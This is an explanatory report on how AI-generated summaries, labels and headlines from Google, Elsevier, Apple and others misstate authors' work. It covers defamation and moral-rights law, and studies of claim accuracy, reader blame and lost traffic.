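# Harms to authors when AI systems annotate or summarize their work

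## What is AI annotation, and what can it cost an author?

AI annotation is machine-generated text about a work, shown with the work, above it or in its place. Search engines, newspapers, journal publishers, booksellers and social media platforms now produce it, usually without asking the author. Reviewers, abstract writers and fact-checkers have long done similar jobs by hand, but software can do them for every article on a site, and the company running the software often controls the page where readers first see the article.

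AI annotation takes four forms. Suppose Ruth Keane writes a newspaper column arguing that her city should close Market Street to cars at weekends, but only after it adds buses. A summary condenses the work: "Keane wants Market Street free of cars at weekends once more buses are running." A stance label assigns the work a political position or a side in a dispute: "This column is Center Left." A note corrects a fact or adds one: "The city counted 7,400 cars a day on Market Street, not 9,000, as Keane wrote." An AI rebuttal presents an argument against the work: "Shopkeepers on streets that other cities have closed report fewer customers."

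These annotations can go wrong in different ways. A reader can check the summary against the column and the note against the city's traffic count. The label is harder to test because no document establishes where the center is. Every word of the rebuttal might be true, but it would still be unfair to Keane if it argued against closing the street without adding buses, a plan she never proposed.

### Where the text stands

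The same AI-written sentence can harm an author more or less depending on whether readers see it before the author's words, after them, or instead of them.

Annotation leaves the author with the least when it replaces the author's own words. Google Discover, the personalized feed in Google's phone app, now puts generated headlines on other people's articles. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) gives the example of "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Discover attached to a PCMag article that had reported the opposite. Someone who scrolls past reads only Google's headline and nothing PCMag wrote. Google says these headlines are only titles for "trending topics", but the Review points out that they often link to a single story.

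When AI text appears above a work, fewer people may read the original, even though it is still available. The best-known case is AI Overviews, the generated answers with source links that Google has shown above its search results since 2024. UnHerd (2025) reports a Pew Research finding that people clicked on a link in 8% of searches when an AI summary appeared, against 15% when none did. Some of that gap could come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary, but many readers evidently read only the summary. In late 2025, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that publishes many of the field's papers, also began showing AI summaries by default on article pages. Readers had to select a tab to see the author's abstract. WS-DL's *If LLMs Can Write Abstracts* (2026), a blog post by a researcher in the field, calls the summary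 a "rival abstract".

Readers can compare an annotation with a work more easily when the two appear side by side. Amazon's "Ask this Book", launched in December 2025 on some Kindle devices and the Kindle app for iPhones, lets readers highlight a passage and ask a chatbot to explain it while the author's sentences are still at hand. An annotation placed below a work reads as a reply to it. For example, Euronews (2025) found that a button on Los Angeles Times opinion pieces takes readers to a label, a summary and opposing views at the foot of the page.

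In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI summary's position matters by showing 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle, stressing either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes toward its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. Moving the summary from the middle to the top added a smaller shift, statistically clear only for summaries that stressed harms. Position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The researchers had expected position to matter because of anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on whatever information comes first.

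So the evidence that a summary sways readers is stronger than the evidence that its place on the page does. The experiment also concerned topics rather than particular authors' works, so it is weak evidence that a bad summary above Keane's column overrides the column for people who go on to read it. The larger worry is the people who read only the summary.

### Author, publisher, operator, reader

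Four parties have a stake when an AI system annotates a work: the author, who wrote it; the publisher, which issued it; the operator, which is the company or body that runs the system and displays its output; and the reader, who sees that output. One company can be both publisher and operator, as when a newspaper labels its own columns.

Authors and publishers often have different interests in AI summaries, so they aren't always on the same side against the technology company. Keane's newspaper wants visits and subscriptions, and a summary that keeps people on the site may serve it well even if it oversimplifies her argument. She wants readers to know what she actually argued, because her name is on the column and her next editor will judge her by it. A summary can also help the author and hurt the publisher. An accurate search summary that credits Keane brings her case to people who would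 never have opened the paper. She may be delighted, while the paper has lost a visit and the advertising that went with it.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objects that Amazon added "Ask this Book" without permission from authors or publishers and, as of January 2026, let neither opt out. Amazon replied that the feature extends the existing search function in its Kindle apps and needs no license.

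Authors also want different things. A legal scholar writing in WisBlawg (2026), a University of Wisconsin law blog, tried AI tools on their own scholarship and liked some of the results. The scholar considers AI-made versions of research a promising way to reach a wider audience. Their first condition is quality, because a version that distorts the research damages the author's reputation and the work's visibility.

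### Reputation, consent and accurate representation

Complaints about AI annotation often conflate three of an author's interests. Reputation is what other people think of her. Consent is her say over whether the annotation appears. Accurate representation means the annotation matches what she wrote and credits the right person for it. Keane can lose any one of these without losing the other two.

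If the newspaper posts the correct summary, including the buses, without telling her, nobody will think less of her or learn anything false. But she will have had no say over the sentence that introduces her column. If asked, she might have refused it or written a better one.

Now suppose she agreed to summaries in her contract, and the software says she stood on Market Street and counted the cars herself. That summary is false, even though she consented to being summarized and the claim has impressed readers and, if anything, improved her reputation.

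An annotation can also harm only an author's reputation. Keane agrees to have her work annotated, and a note correctly points out that her traffic figure is wrong. Some readers reasonably trust her less afterwards. It is hard to see that anyone has wronged her, so an author who shows only that an annotation made her look bad has not yet shown that anything was wrong with the annotation.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that plagiarism usually harms both the author, who loses credit, and readers, who are deceived about the source. The paper coins "semi-plagiarism" for generated answers that list sources without making clear which part came from where. It also describes how Perplexity, an AI search company, repackaged a Forbes story, pushed it to subscribers' phones and turned it into a podcast, crediting Forbes only through small "F" buttons. Readers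 cannot check a sentence if they cannot tell which source it came from, though "semi-plagiarism" is a strong word for a practice that does name its sources.

Misattribution, the reverse error, credits an author or outlet with words or views that are not theirs. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues warn in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that when an AI system cites a publisher, readers may attribute the system's mistakes to the publisher.

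In practice, all three interests are often harmed at once. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* reports that the publisher Elsevier attached AI-generated questions and answers to a paper by a researcher named Williams-Hoffman, and that these misstated her method. She explained that three measurements would have been nowhere near enough to support the study's conclusions, and said she would herself "toss" a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. A colleague who trusted the Q&A therefore had grounds to reject hers. Nobody had told her that the Q&A existed. Getting it corrected took several weeks and many messages, after which the whole section disappeared, again without her knowledge. She could not say how long the error had been online, so it is not known how many people it misled.

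### The work and the person who wrote it

Courts treat a false statement about a column, such as "Keane's column gets the traffic figures wrong", differently from a false statement about its author, such as "Keane takes money from the bus company", though both may hurt Keane.

Defamation is a false statement about an identifiable person or firm that is communicated to others and damages reputation. In the United States, the person suing must also prove fault. A private individual must show that the speaker was at least careless about the truth, while a public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

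A false statement that disparages a work but not its author usually falls under injurious falsehood, a separate branch of law that protects financial interests rather than reputation and is less generous to the person suing. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law, that person must prove that the statement was false, that whoever published it knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that it cost them money. In one of its illustrations, a cigarette company broadcasts a list of the ten most popular songs of the week and leaves out songs that belong on it, so the songs' publisher loses customers. The company is not liable because it believed its list, even though a reasonable check would have exposed the mistake. An operator whose software carelessly but honestly misdescribes Keane's column would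 seem to be in much the same position.

English law has a similar claim, malicious falsehood. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Malicious falsehood* that the claimant need not prove damage to reputation, as they would in defamation, but the defendant must have published the falsehood maliciously.

Some criticism of a work is also criticism of its maker. The American Law Institute applies this to a statement about a product when it fairly implies that the seller is dishonest, lacks integrity or is defrauding the public. Writing that Keane invented the traffic count in her column accuses her of dishonesty, whereas calling the column thin criticizes only the column.

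A false account of a text can cross that line without mentioning the author's character. In *Moldea v. New York Times Co* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit by the investigative journalist Dan Moldea over a review that found "too much sloppy journalism" in his book on organized crime and professional football. The judges held that a reviewer's interpretation is safe if the text can rationally support it. But they said that if the review had claimed the book called African-Americans poor football coaches, when nothing in the book hinted at this, a jury could have found that the review libeled Moldea by portraying him as a racist. Generated summaries can make this kind of mistake. One that wrongly attributed a slur to Keane's column would misrepresent the column and, by implication, her.

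Three other bodies of law are relevant to her position. Moral rights are an author's personal rights in a work, chiefly to be named and to object to distortion, and are separate from the right to be paid. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty (*Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques*, 1971), the author keeps them even after selling the economic rights.

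Copyright gives the author, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying and adapting the work. It does not cover bare facts. The treaty's English text, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, expressly excludes "news of the day".

Intermediary immunity protects services that carry other people's content from liability for it. In the United States, it rests on Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, which covers information from "another information content provider". An operator that generates its own summary may therefore not be protected.

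### What readers gain

Readers have interests in annotation that authors do not share. The note about Keane's traffic figure embarrasses her but helps anyone who was going to repeat the figure. A rebuttal can supply an argument that a columnist left out, and the Los Angeles Times states in *L.A. Times Insights* that the purpose is to give readers additional perspectives.

Summaries save time, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summarized texts than from full ones. Amazon makes a similar case for its Kindle chatbot. It told the Authors Guild that readers already search the internet when they have questions about a book, and that answering them inside the book, without spoilers, keeps people reading. Amazon has a product to sell, but its argument will make sense to anyone who has lost track of the characters in a long novel.

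Pattison and colleagues argue more broadly, on the reader's behalf, that software that searches, compares and summarizes for people can serve those people's own goals, whereas much of the present web exists to capture attention and sell it. They think it is a mistake to compare AI mediation with a neutral page, because the page was never neutral. They still want AI companies to keep attribution prominent, mainly so that readers can trace where a claim came from.

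Annotation may also improve readers' replies. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) ran two experiments on simulated social media platforms and found that AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic. People also engaged less, which a platform or an author hoping for a lively response might consider a loss.

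## How do AI summaries misstate what an author wrote?

Google produces an AI Overview in four steps: it decides whether a search should get one, retrieves web pages, has a language model write an answer from those pages, and adds links to them as citations. Errors can occur at any step. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked almost 100,000 statements from finished Overviews against the pages cited for them.

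### From search to summary

Most searches do not trigger an Overview. Google says it shows one when it is confident of the quality and the generated text adds something to the ordinary results, and that it holds back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. When the three researchers ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026, 13.7% produced an Overview, compared with 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. A bad decision at this stage puts a summary where a list of links would have been safer, even though Google has not yet written anything false. On April 2, the day the Artemis II Moon mission launched, 32.1% of searches produced an Overview, more than twice the average, although a launch is the kind of fast-changing topic on which Google says it holds back.

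Retrieval determines which writers an AI answer can draw on. The median Overview cites eight pages, and nearly 30% of the cited sites do not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Some of the pages are unsuitable sources. *Publishers can't control AI answers. They can't ignore them either*, in Fast Company Middle East, recalls that AI Overviews once recommended glue as a pizza ingredient because of a joke on Reddit. Other pages are planted. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a fake blog post naming himself the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist on Earth, and AI Overviews were repeating it within a day. Isis Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told the magazine that most highly rated sites block many AI crawlers, while most low-quality sites allow them. If Ruth Keane's newspaper blocks them, a summary of her views on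 Market Street may be based on someone else's careless account of her column.

A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then condenses the retrieved pages into prose. Google argues that summaries based on web pages contain fewer fabrications than chatbot answers based only on training data. These summaries can still misstate what a page says. Blachez described several chatbots that confirmed a false report of an Iranian attack on a Pakistani-flagged tanker, citing the fact-checking site Snopes, which had debunked it. Summaries also drop qualifiers. A reporter may write "alleged" once and expect readers to apply it to a whole sequence of events, but a model may include the events without the word.

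Citations in AI answers often don't let a reader trace a claim to a page. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 organizations graded answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found links to pages that had never existed, some supposedly on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK feared that people who followed a dead link on a polarizing topic would think it had quietly taken a story down. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the phrase "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Such references misattribute claims to the author or outlet they link to.

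Someone who spots a false sentence usually cannot tell which step produced it, because Google does not disclose exactly what text its model received. The sentence may also be gone the next day. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared Overviews for the same search on different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. An author may therefore complain about a summary that no longer appears, while the next reader sees a new one with different mistakes.

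### Six errors in one summary

Suppose Keane's column contains this passage:

> The council voted in March to keep Market Street open to cars. It should think again. Last Saturday I asked 50 shoppers there how they had come, and 31 said by bus. The street should close to cars at weekends, but only once the city has added more buses. Dan Ortiz, who runs the hardware store, disagrees. "Closing the street would finish half the shops on it," he told me.

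An AI summary of it reads:

> Ruth Keane wants Market Street closed to cars at weekends. Most of the city's shoppers travel by bus, and the council voted in March to close the street. A trial closure cut traffic by 40%. "Cars are strangling this street," Keane writes, though she warns that closing it would put half the shops out of business.

Keane wants the closure only after the city adds buses, but the opening sentence leaves out that condition. Without it, she seems willing to strand the people she interviewed. The sentence stays close to what she wrote, so the omission is hard to notice.

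The line about the city's shoppers is an overgeneralization. Keane asked 50 people on one street on one Saturday, and she drew no conclusion about anyone else. A reader who knows how little 50 interviews can prove will blame her for a claim the software added.

The summary also contradicts the column, since the council voted to keep the street open. The broadcasters found a real case involving Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after 38 years. According to ChatGPT's answer, the police reopened their investigation after he was exonerated. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought it was materially unfair to the police.

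The trial closure took place in another city that also has a Market Street. The model merged two sources, each of which may be accurate. Yle found that assistants often did this with developing stories, combining articles from different dates into a misleading narrative.

Keane never wrote that cars were strangling the street. AI systems do invent quotations like this one. When asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity produced two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third. Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, had said her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity kept her meaning but changed her words, attributing "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" to her in quotation marks. In the BBC/EBU study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations.

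Finally, the summary attributes Ortiz's warning to Keane. For a columnist this may be the worst error of the six, because it makes her appear to argue for the other side. The broadcasters found several errors of this kind. Copilot stated as fact the opinion of a politician interviewed by Czech Radio that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Gemini credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, with views on climate change and the Los Angeles fires that CBC could trace only to experts it had interviewed. Perplexity presented as ordinary reporting a satirical Radio France column's joke about the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla.

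An AI summary can attribute a view to an outlet that has published nothing on the subject. Perplexity found no coverage of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

### Checking 98,020 claims

Claim fidelity is the degree to which a summary's cited sources support each of its statements. It differs from truth. An Overview that repeated Germain's false boast about hot dogs was faithful to his blog post, and a model can also add a true fact that appears in none of the pages it cites.

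To measure fidelity, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected trending searches from Google's public lists over 40 days, ran each one in a fresh browser, and saved any Overview along with the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each Overview into atomic claims, which are statements of a single fact that make sense on their own. It compared each claim with the full text of all the cited pages the researchers had been able to download, and gave the claim one of five labels.

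Two of the labels, "clear" and "vague", count as support. A claim is "clear" if a page states it outright and "vague" if a page backs it in broader or less precise terms. It is "incorrect" if a cited page contradicts it, "ambiguous" if the cited pages disagree with one another, and "omitted" if none of them mentions it.

Of 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews, 11.0% were unsupported. The retrieved text did not address 7.0% of all claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with cited material, either because a page contradicted them (2.7%) or because the pages disagreed (1.4%). For instance, one Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A person who reads only the Overview cannot notice such a conflict.

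Two people checked samples of the model's work. They found 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 it had extracted, and 273 facts it should have extracted but missed. They agreed with 98 of 100 of its verdicts on whether the sources supported a claim, and in both disagreements the model had overstated the support. This is reassuring about the claims it marked as unsupported, but less so about the "clear" ones, because the check covered only 20 of those 82,933 claims.

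The true rate could well be lower than 11.0%. The researchers did not read cited pages on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other social platforms, so a claim taken from one of those pages could count as unsupported. If every claim that might have come from such a page did, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Paywalls hid part of fewer than 1% of pages, but over half the claims in the climate category failed, mostly because Overviews gave live temperatures and forecasts and the cited pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

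The 11.0% is a good measure of how often Overviews state facts that their sources don't back, but a poor guide to how often they distort an author's argument. The label "omitted" refers to something missing from the source, not from the summary. "Keane wants Market Street closed to cars at weekends" might pass as supported, because her column contains that proposal and the check doesn't cover what the summary left out. The researchers also told the model to skip opinions and value judgments when it extracted claims, although it kept statements about who had said what. In addition, half of the searches were about sport.

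The sites cited in Google's AI Overviews were fairly credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary first-page results. But the researchers found that a source's quality was largely independent of how accurately the Overviews represented its claims. This finding is rough, because the scores rate whole sites rather than articles and only 60% of the citations had one. It still makes sense, since choosing a page and representing it correctly are separate tasks. A careful author at a respected newspaper is more likely to be cited, but that gives them little protection against a bad paraphrase.

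Topic made more difference. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of claims about politics, but only 85.9% of claims about shopping, even after the researchers removed a search that depended on changing product listings. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter standards where errors do more damage.

### From one claim to a whole summary

An 11% error rate sounds tolerable, but the median Overview contained 12 claims. If each has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 12 are supported is 0.89 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 0.25. The chance of at least one unsupported claim is therefore

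1 − (1 − 0.11)¹² = 1 − 0.89¹² ≈ 0.75.

This calculation assumes that every claim in a summary is equally likely to be unsupported, and that finding one unsupported claim doesn't change the chance of finding another. With the lower rate of 5.3%, the same calculation gives about 48%.

The observed share was 58%, since 41.9% of the Overviews had no unsupported claims. It is below 75% partly because errors cluster. One unsuitable page can cause errors in several sentences, and 64 Overviews had no supported claims. Overviews also vary in length, and shorter ones have fewer claims that could be unsupported. An Overview that cites Keane's column will usually cite several other pages, and the unsupported claim may have nothing to do with her, so the 58% figure doesn't measure her chance of being misrepresented.

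### Why other studies report higher rates

Other researchers have published figures several times higher. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared chatbot summaries with the original scientific texts. These studies and the broadcasters' measured different things.

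| Study | Material | Unit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 7,491 AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Claim | Full text of cited pages | 11.0% unsupported |
| Oumi | AI Overviews on SimpleQA questions, early 2026 | Claim | Cited passages only | 33% unsupported |
| BBC/EBU | 2,709 chatbot answers about news, mid-2025 | Whole answer | Journalists' judgment | 45% with a significant issue |
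| Peters and Chin-Yee | 4,900 chatbot summaries of science, published 2025 | Whole summary | Original text | 26–73% overgeneralized, for three of ten models |

The top two rows cover the same Google product only weeks apart, but one rate is three times the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how much of each source the researchers read. Many links in an Overview lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared claims with those passages alone. If the support for a claim appeared two paragraphs further down, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, while a check of the full page would find the support. The questions also differed, since people write SimpleQA questions to be hard, while trending searches are whatever the public wants to look up. The Times, in an extract on beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, said the faulty answers linked to "websites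 that did not completely support the information". That claims more than the test showed, because Oumi did not check whole websites.

Oumi found that 91% of Overviews answered the question correctly in early 2026, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. According to The Decoder, the links failed to back up 37% of correct answers in October 2025, when Overviews ran on Gemini 2, and 56% the following February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Although accuracy rose over the same months, the answers became harder to check.

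Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the test. That addresses the wrong answers but not the difference from real searches. Oumi also used its own unreleased model to judge whether claims were supported, checked only a small sample of the verdicts by hand, and sells tools for building such models.

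The broadcasters' 45% is the share of whole answers with at least one serious fault, so it can't be compared directly with the 11.0%. Counted by whole answers, the 58% of AI Overviews with an unsupported claim looks worse, but the journalists were looking for significant problems and would have let many small ones pass. They were also looking for more kinds of problem. Sourcing caused the most failures, in 31% of answers, including answers with no links at all. Inaccuracy caused failures in 20%, and confusion of fact with opinion in 6%.

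The wording of the prompts may have raised the sourcing figure. The journalists began each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and according to the report, Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The graders were also judging how software had treated their own employers' journalism, so they knew the stories well but had an interest in the outcome.

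The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The rounds used different versions of some products, so better models may not account for all of the drop. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when the EBU called for new AI rules in July 2026, coverage such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 results, which describe assistants that have since been replaced several times.

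Peters and Chin-Yee counted only one kind of error, conclusions that became broader in the summary. For example, a trial might find that a drug eased pain in 40 adults with arthritis, and a summary might report that the drug eases pain. Checking claims one at a time can easily miss this. Most of the ten models they tested made this error even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and the rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%.

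They also compared the models' summaries of science with summaries written by people, and found that the odds of overgeneralizing were 4.85 times as high for the models. If people overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, which is less than three times as many. Human summarizers also overgeneralize, and authors have long complained about it, but the models did so far more often.

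All ten models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems readers use today. But Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than earlier ones, so an author cannot assume that the next upgrade will restore missing qualifiers.

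## Who do readers blame for a wrong summary?

More people hold the AI company responsible for a wrong summary than the source it summarized, but many say they would also trust the source less. The second finding relies on people predicting their own reactions. Researchers have better evidence on whether readers open the original work, where they could see that the summary was wrong.

### How the software's mistake becomes the author's

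Suppose an AI Overview states that Ruth Keane wants Market Street closed to cars at weekends and leaves out what she wrote about buses. It links to her newspaper, but a man who reads the summary doesn't open her column. A month later, he remembers that Keane had a plan that would have stranded half the city's shoppers, but not that he got this from Google. He blames Keane because hers was the only name he had to attach to the idea.

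The clearest real case involved Apple Intelligence, which was condensing news notifications on iPhones in December 2024. According to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*, one summary of a BBC story falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, and it looked like the BBC's own report. A notification is short and comes from one outlet, so a reader has nobody else to blame and may see no need to open the story. Apple suspended the news summaries in January 2025. Deborah Turness, then the head of BBC News, urged other technology companies to pull back theirs too and offered to work with them on a solution.

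Google's AI-generated headlines in Discover carry much the same risk. One contradicted PCMag's drone story, and anyone who saw it could reasonably conclude that PCMag had got the story wrong.

Longer AI answers usually name several sources, and readers could blame any of them for an error. In an example from the BBC/EBU study, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact, but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The Radio France journalist who graded the answer objected that the chatbot was spreading false information in the broadcaster's name. A reader who followed the link might have blamed The Telegraph as well.

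### What people say about blame

In 2025, the BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about AI assistants and news. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure that AI answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Another 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when AI summarization caused the error. Yet 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The 23% and 35% figures seem to come from two versions of the same question, so the wording evidently affects the answers a good deal.

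It is also unclear what people meant by "responsible". Some may have believed the BBC got the story wrong and thought less of its journalism. Others may have known that ChatGPT made the mistake but still expected the BBC to police the use of its name. The survey figures don't separate these two groups.

In another result, closer to what an author would worry about, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. But they knew from the question that an AI had written the summary. A reader of a real summary may not realize that, or may never notice the error. The BBC also had an interest in the answer, because it published the figure while calling for AI companies to be held to account.

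Suppose Keane's newspaper gets 1 statement in 100 wrong, and the software garbles another 4. A reader who spots an error in a summary and can't tell where it came from should put the chance that the newspaper made it at about one in five. The reader then has reason to trust the newspaper slightly less, at least until they check the article.

Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, so many people may see no need to check them. If they later learn that a summary was wrong, they may suspect the source before the software.

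For a separate survey, *Generative AI and Audiences*, Ipsos questioned 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 in April and May 2025 about AI in the media more generally. It found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still held media brands directly responsible. Blaming the publisher makes sense when it is also the operator. If Keane's own newspaper posts a wrong summary above her column, readers are right to blame the paper rather than Keane, but they have no way of knowing whether she approved the summary.

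### Whether an AI label protects the author

A clear label might lead readers to blame the software. Most of the relevant experiments tested news labeled as AI-made, rather than one company's summary of another's reporting. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a paper on how disclosing AI use affects readers, reviews several of them. In one, labeling headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. In another, readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy even though they judged the same articles accurate and fair.

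Labels do make people warier, but an operator that labels its summary of Keane's column can't be sure what readers will distrust. Some will discount the summary and look at what she wrote. Others may vaguely feel that both the summary and the column are unreliable. The experiments in the review don't show which reaction is more common, because they did not test a wrong summary alongside a correct original.

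Readers also have to notice the label. Google labels its Overviews "AI Overview", but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery think many of the more than 2 billion people who see them may not realize that a machine wrote the answer. They did not test this, but Google puts Overviews in ordinary search results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot.

### How often readers open the original

People say they check sources fairly often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links, while 28% said they rarely or never did. In a later survey quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news source.

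By contrast, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined browsing records from a panel of users and found that they very rarely clicked on sources cited in Overviews. The study probably missed some clicks, because it counted a visit as coming from the Overview only if the next page matched one of the first three cited links, and most Overviews cite more than three. The data also can't show that Overviews caused people to click less, because the searches that trigger them differ from those that don't.

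Agarwal and Sen (2026) dealt with that problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by running a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

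When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary links to outside websites, on average. People whose Overview the extension had removed made 0.61. The fall is therefore

(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38%.

The share of searches without such a click rose from 54% to 72%. The estimates are slightly larger in a revision that PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates to June 2026, with 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without one.

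The design is strong. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overview caused the difference on other searches. More than 95% of participants noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behavior to suit the researchers. The main weakness is that the sample consisted of paid volunteers on desktop computers, so we can infer little about phone use.

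The Overview's position seemed to matter a great deal. At the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of Overviews, it cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Lower down, it made no difference to clicks. Google decides where to put each Overview, so differences between the searches may explain part of this. In the experiment on mock search pages, by contrast, moving a summary to the top only slightly increased its influence on attitudes.

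Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, so a citation there is a poor substitute for having people read the work.

More than half of the searches would have ended without a click even without an Overview, so these results don't mean that Overviews stopped most people from reading the original. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of all American Google searches in early 2026, including those with no Overview, ended without a visit to a public website. People who never click used to see a list of headlines and extracts, and now they often see a paragraph that reads like a complete answer.

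### What happened to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how Google's AI Overviews affected search traffic to Wikipedia. Google switched on Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not start doing so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers therefore compared search-engine visits to the same articles in different languages before and after May 2024. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the German or French edition to estimate what would have happened to the English one without Overviews.

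The calculation is easy to follow with their averages for almost 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German. Monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or by 15.7%. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or by 10.8%. Dividing what remained of the English traffic by what remained of the German gives

0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945,

a relative fall of about 5.5%. The researchers' statistical model gives 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French, which they translate into roughly 100 million lost visits a month. These estimates, from October 2026, are much lower than the 15% that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery and others have quoted from the same study.

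The method assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in step if Google had changed nothing. That seems roughly right for the five months before the launch, but Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have affected English readers at the same time as the launch. The choice of comparison also matters, since the fall was 16.5% in a check against Japanese articles over a shorter period.

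The studies that found losses of 5% and 38% measured different things. Overviews appeared in 42% of the searches in the Chrome experiment, so losing 0.23 clicks on each of those searches lowers the average across all searches by about 0.10 clicks, from roughly 0.62, a fall of 16%. If all of Wikipedia's loss had come from its American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. The two results are then fairly close, though the comparison is rough because Google extended Overviews to other countries during 2024.

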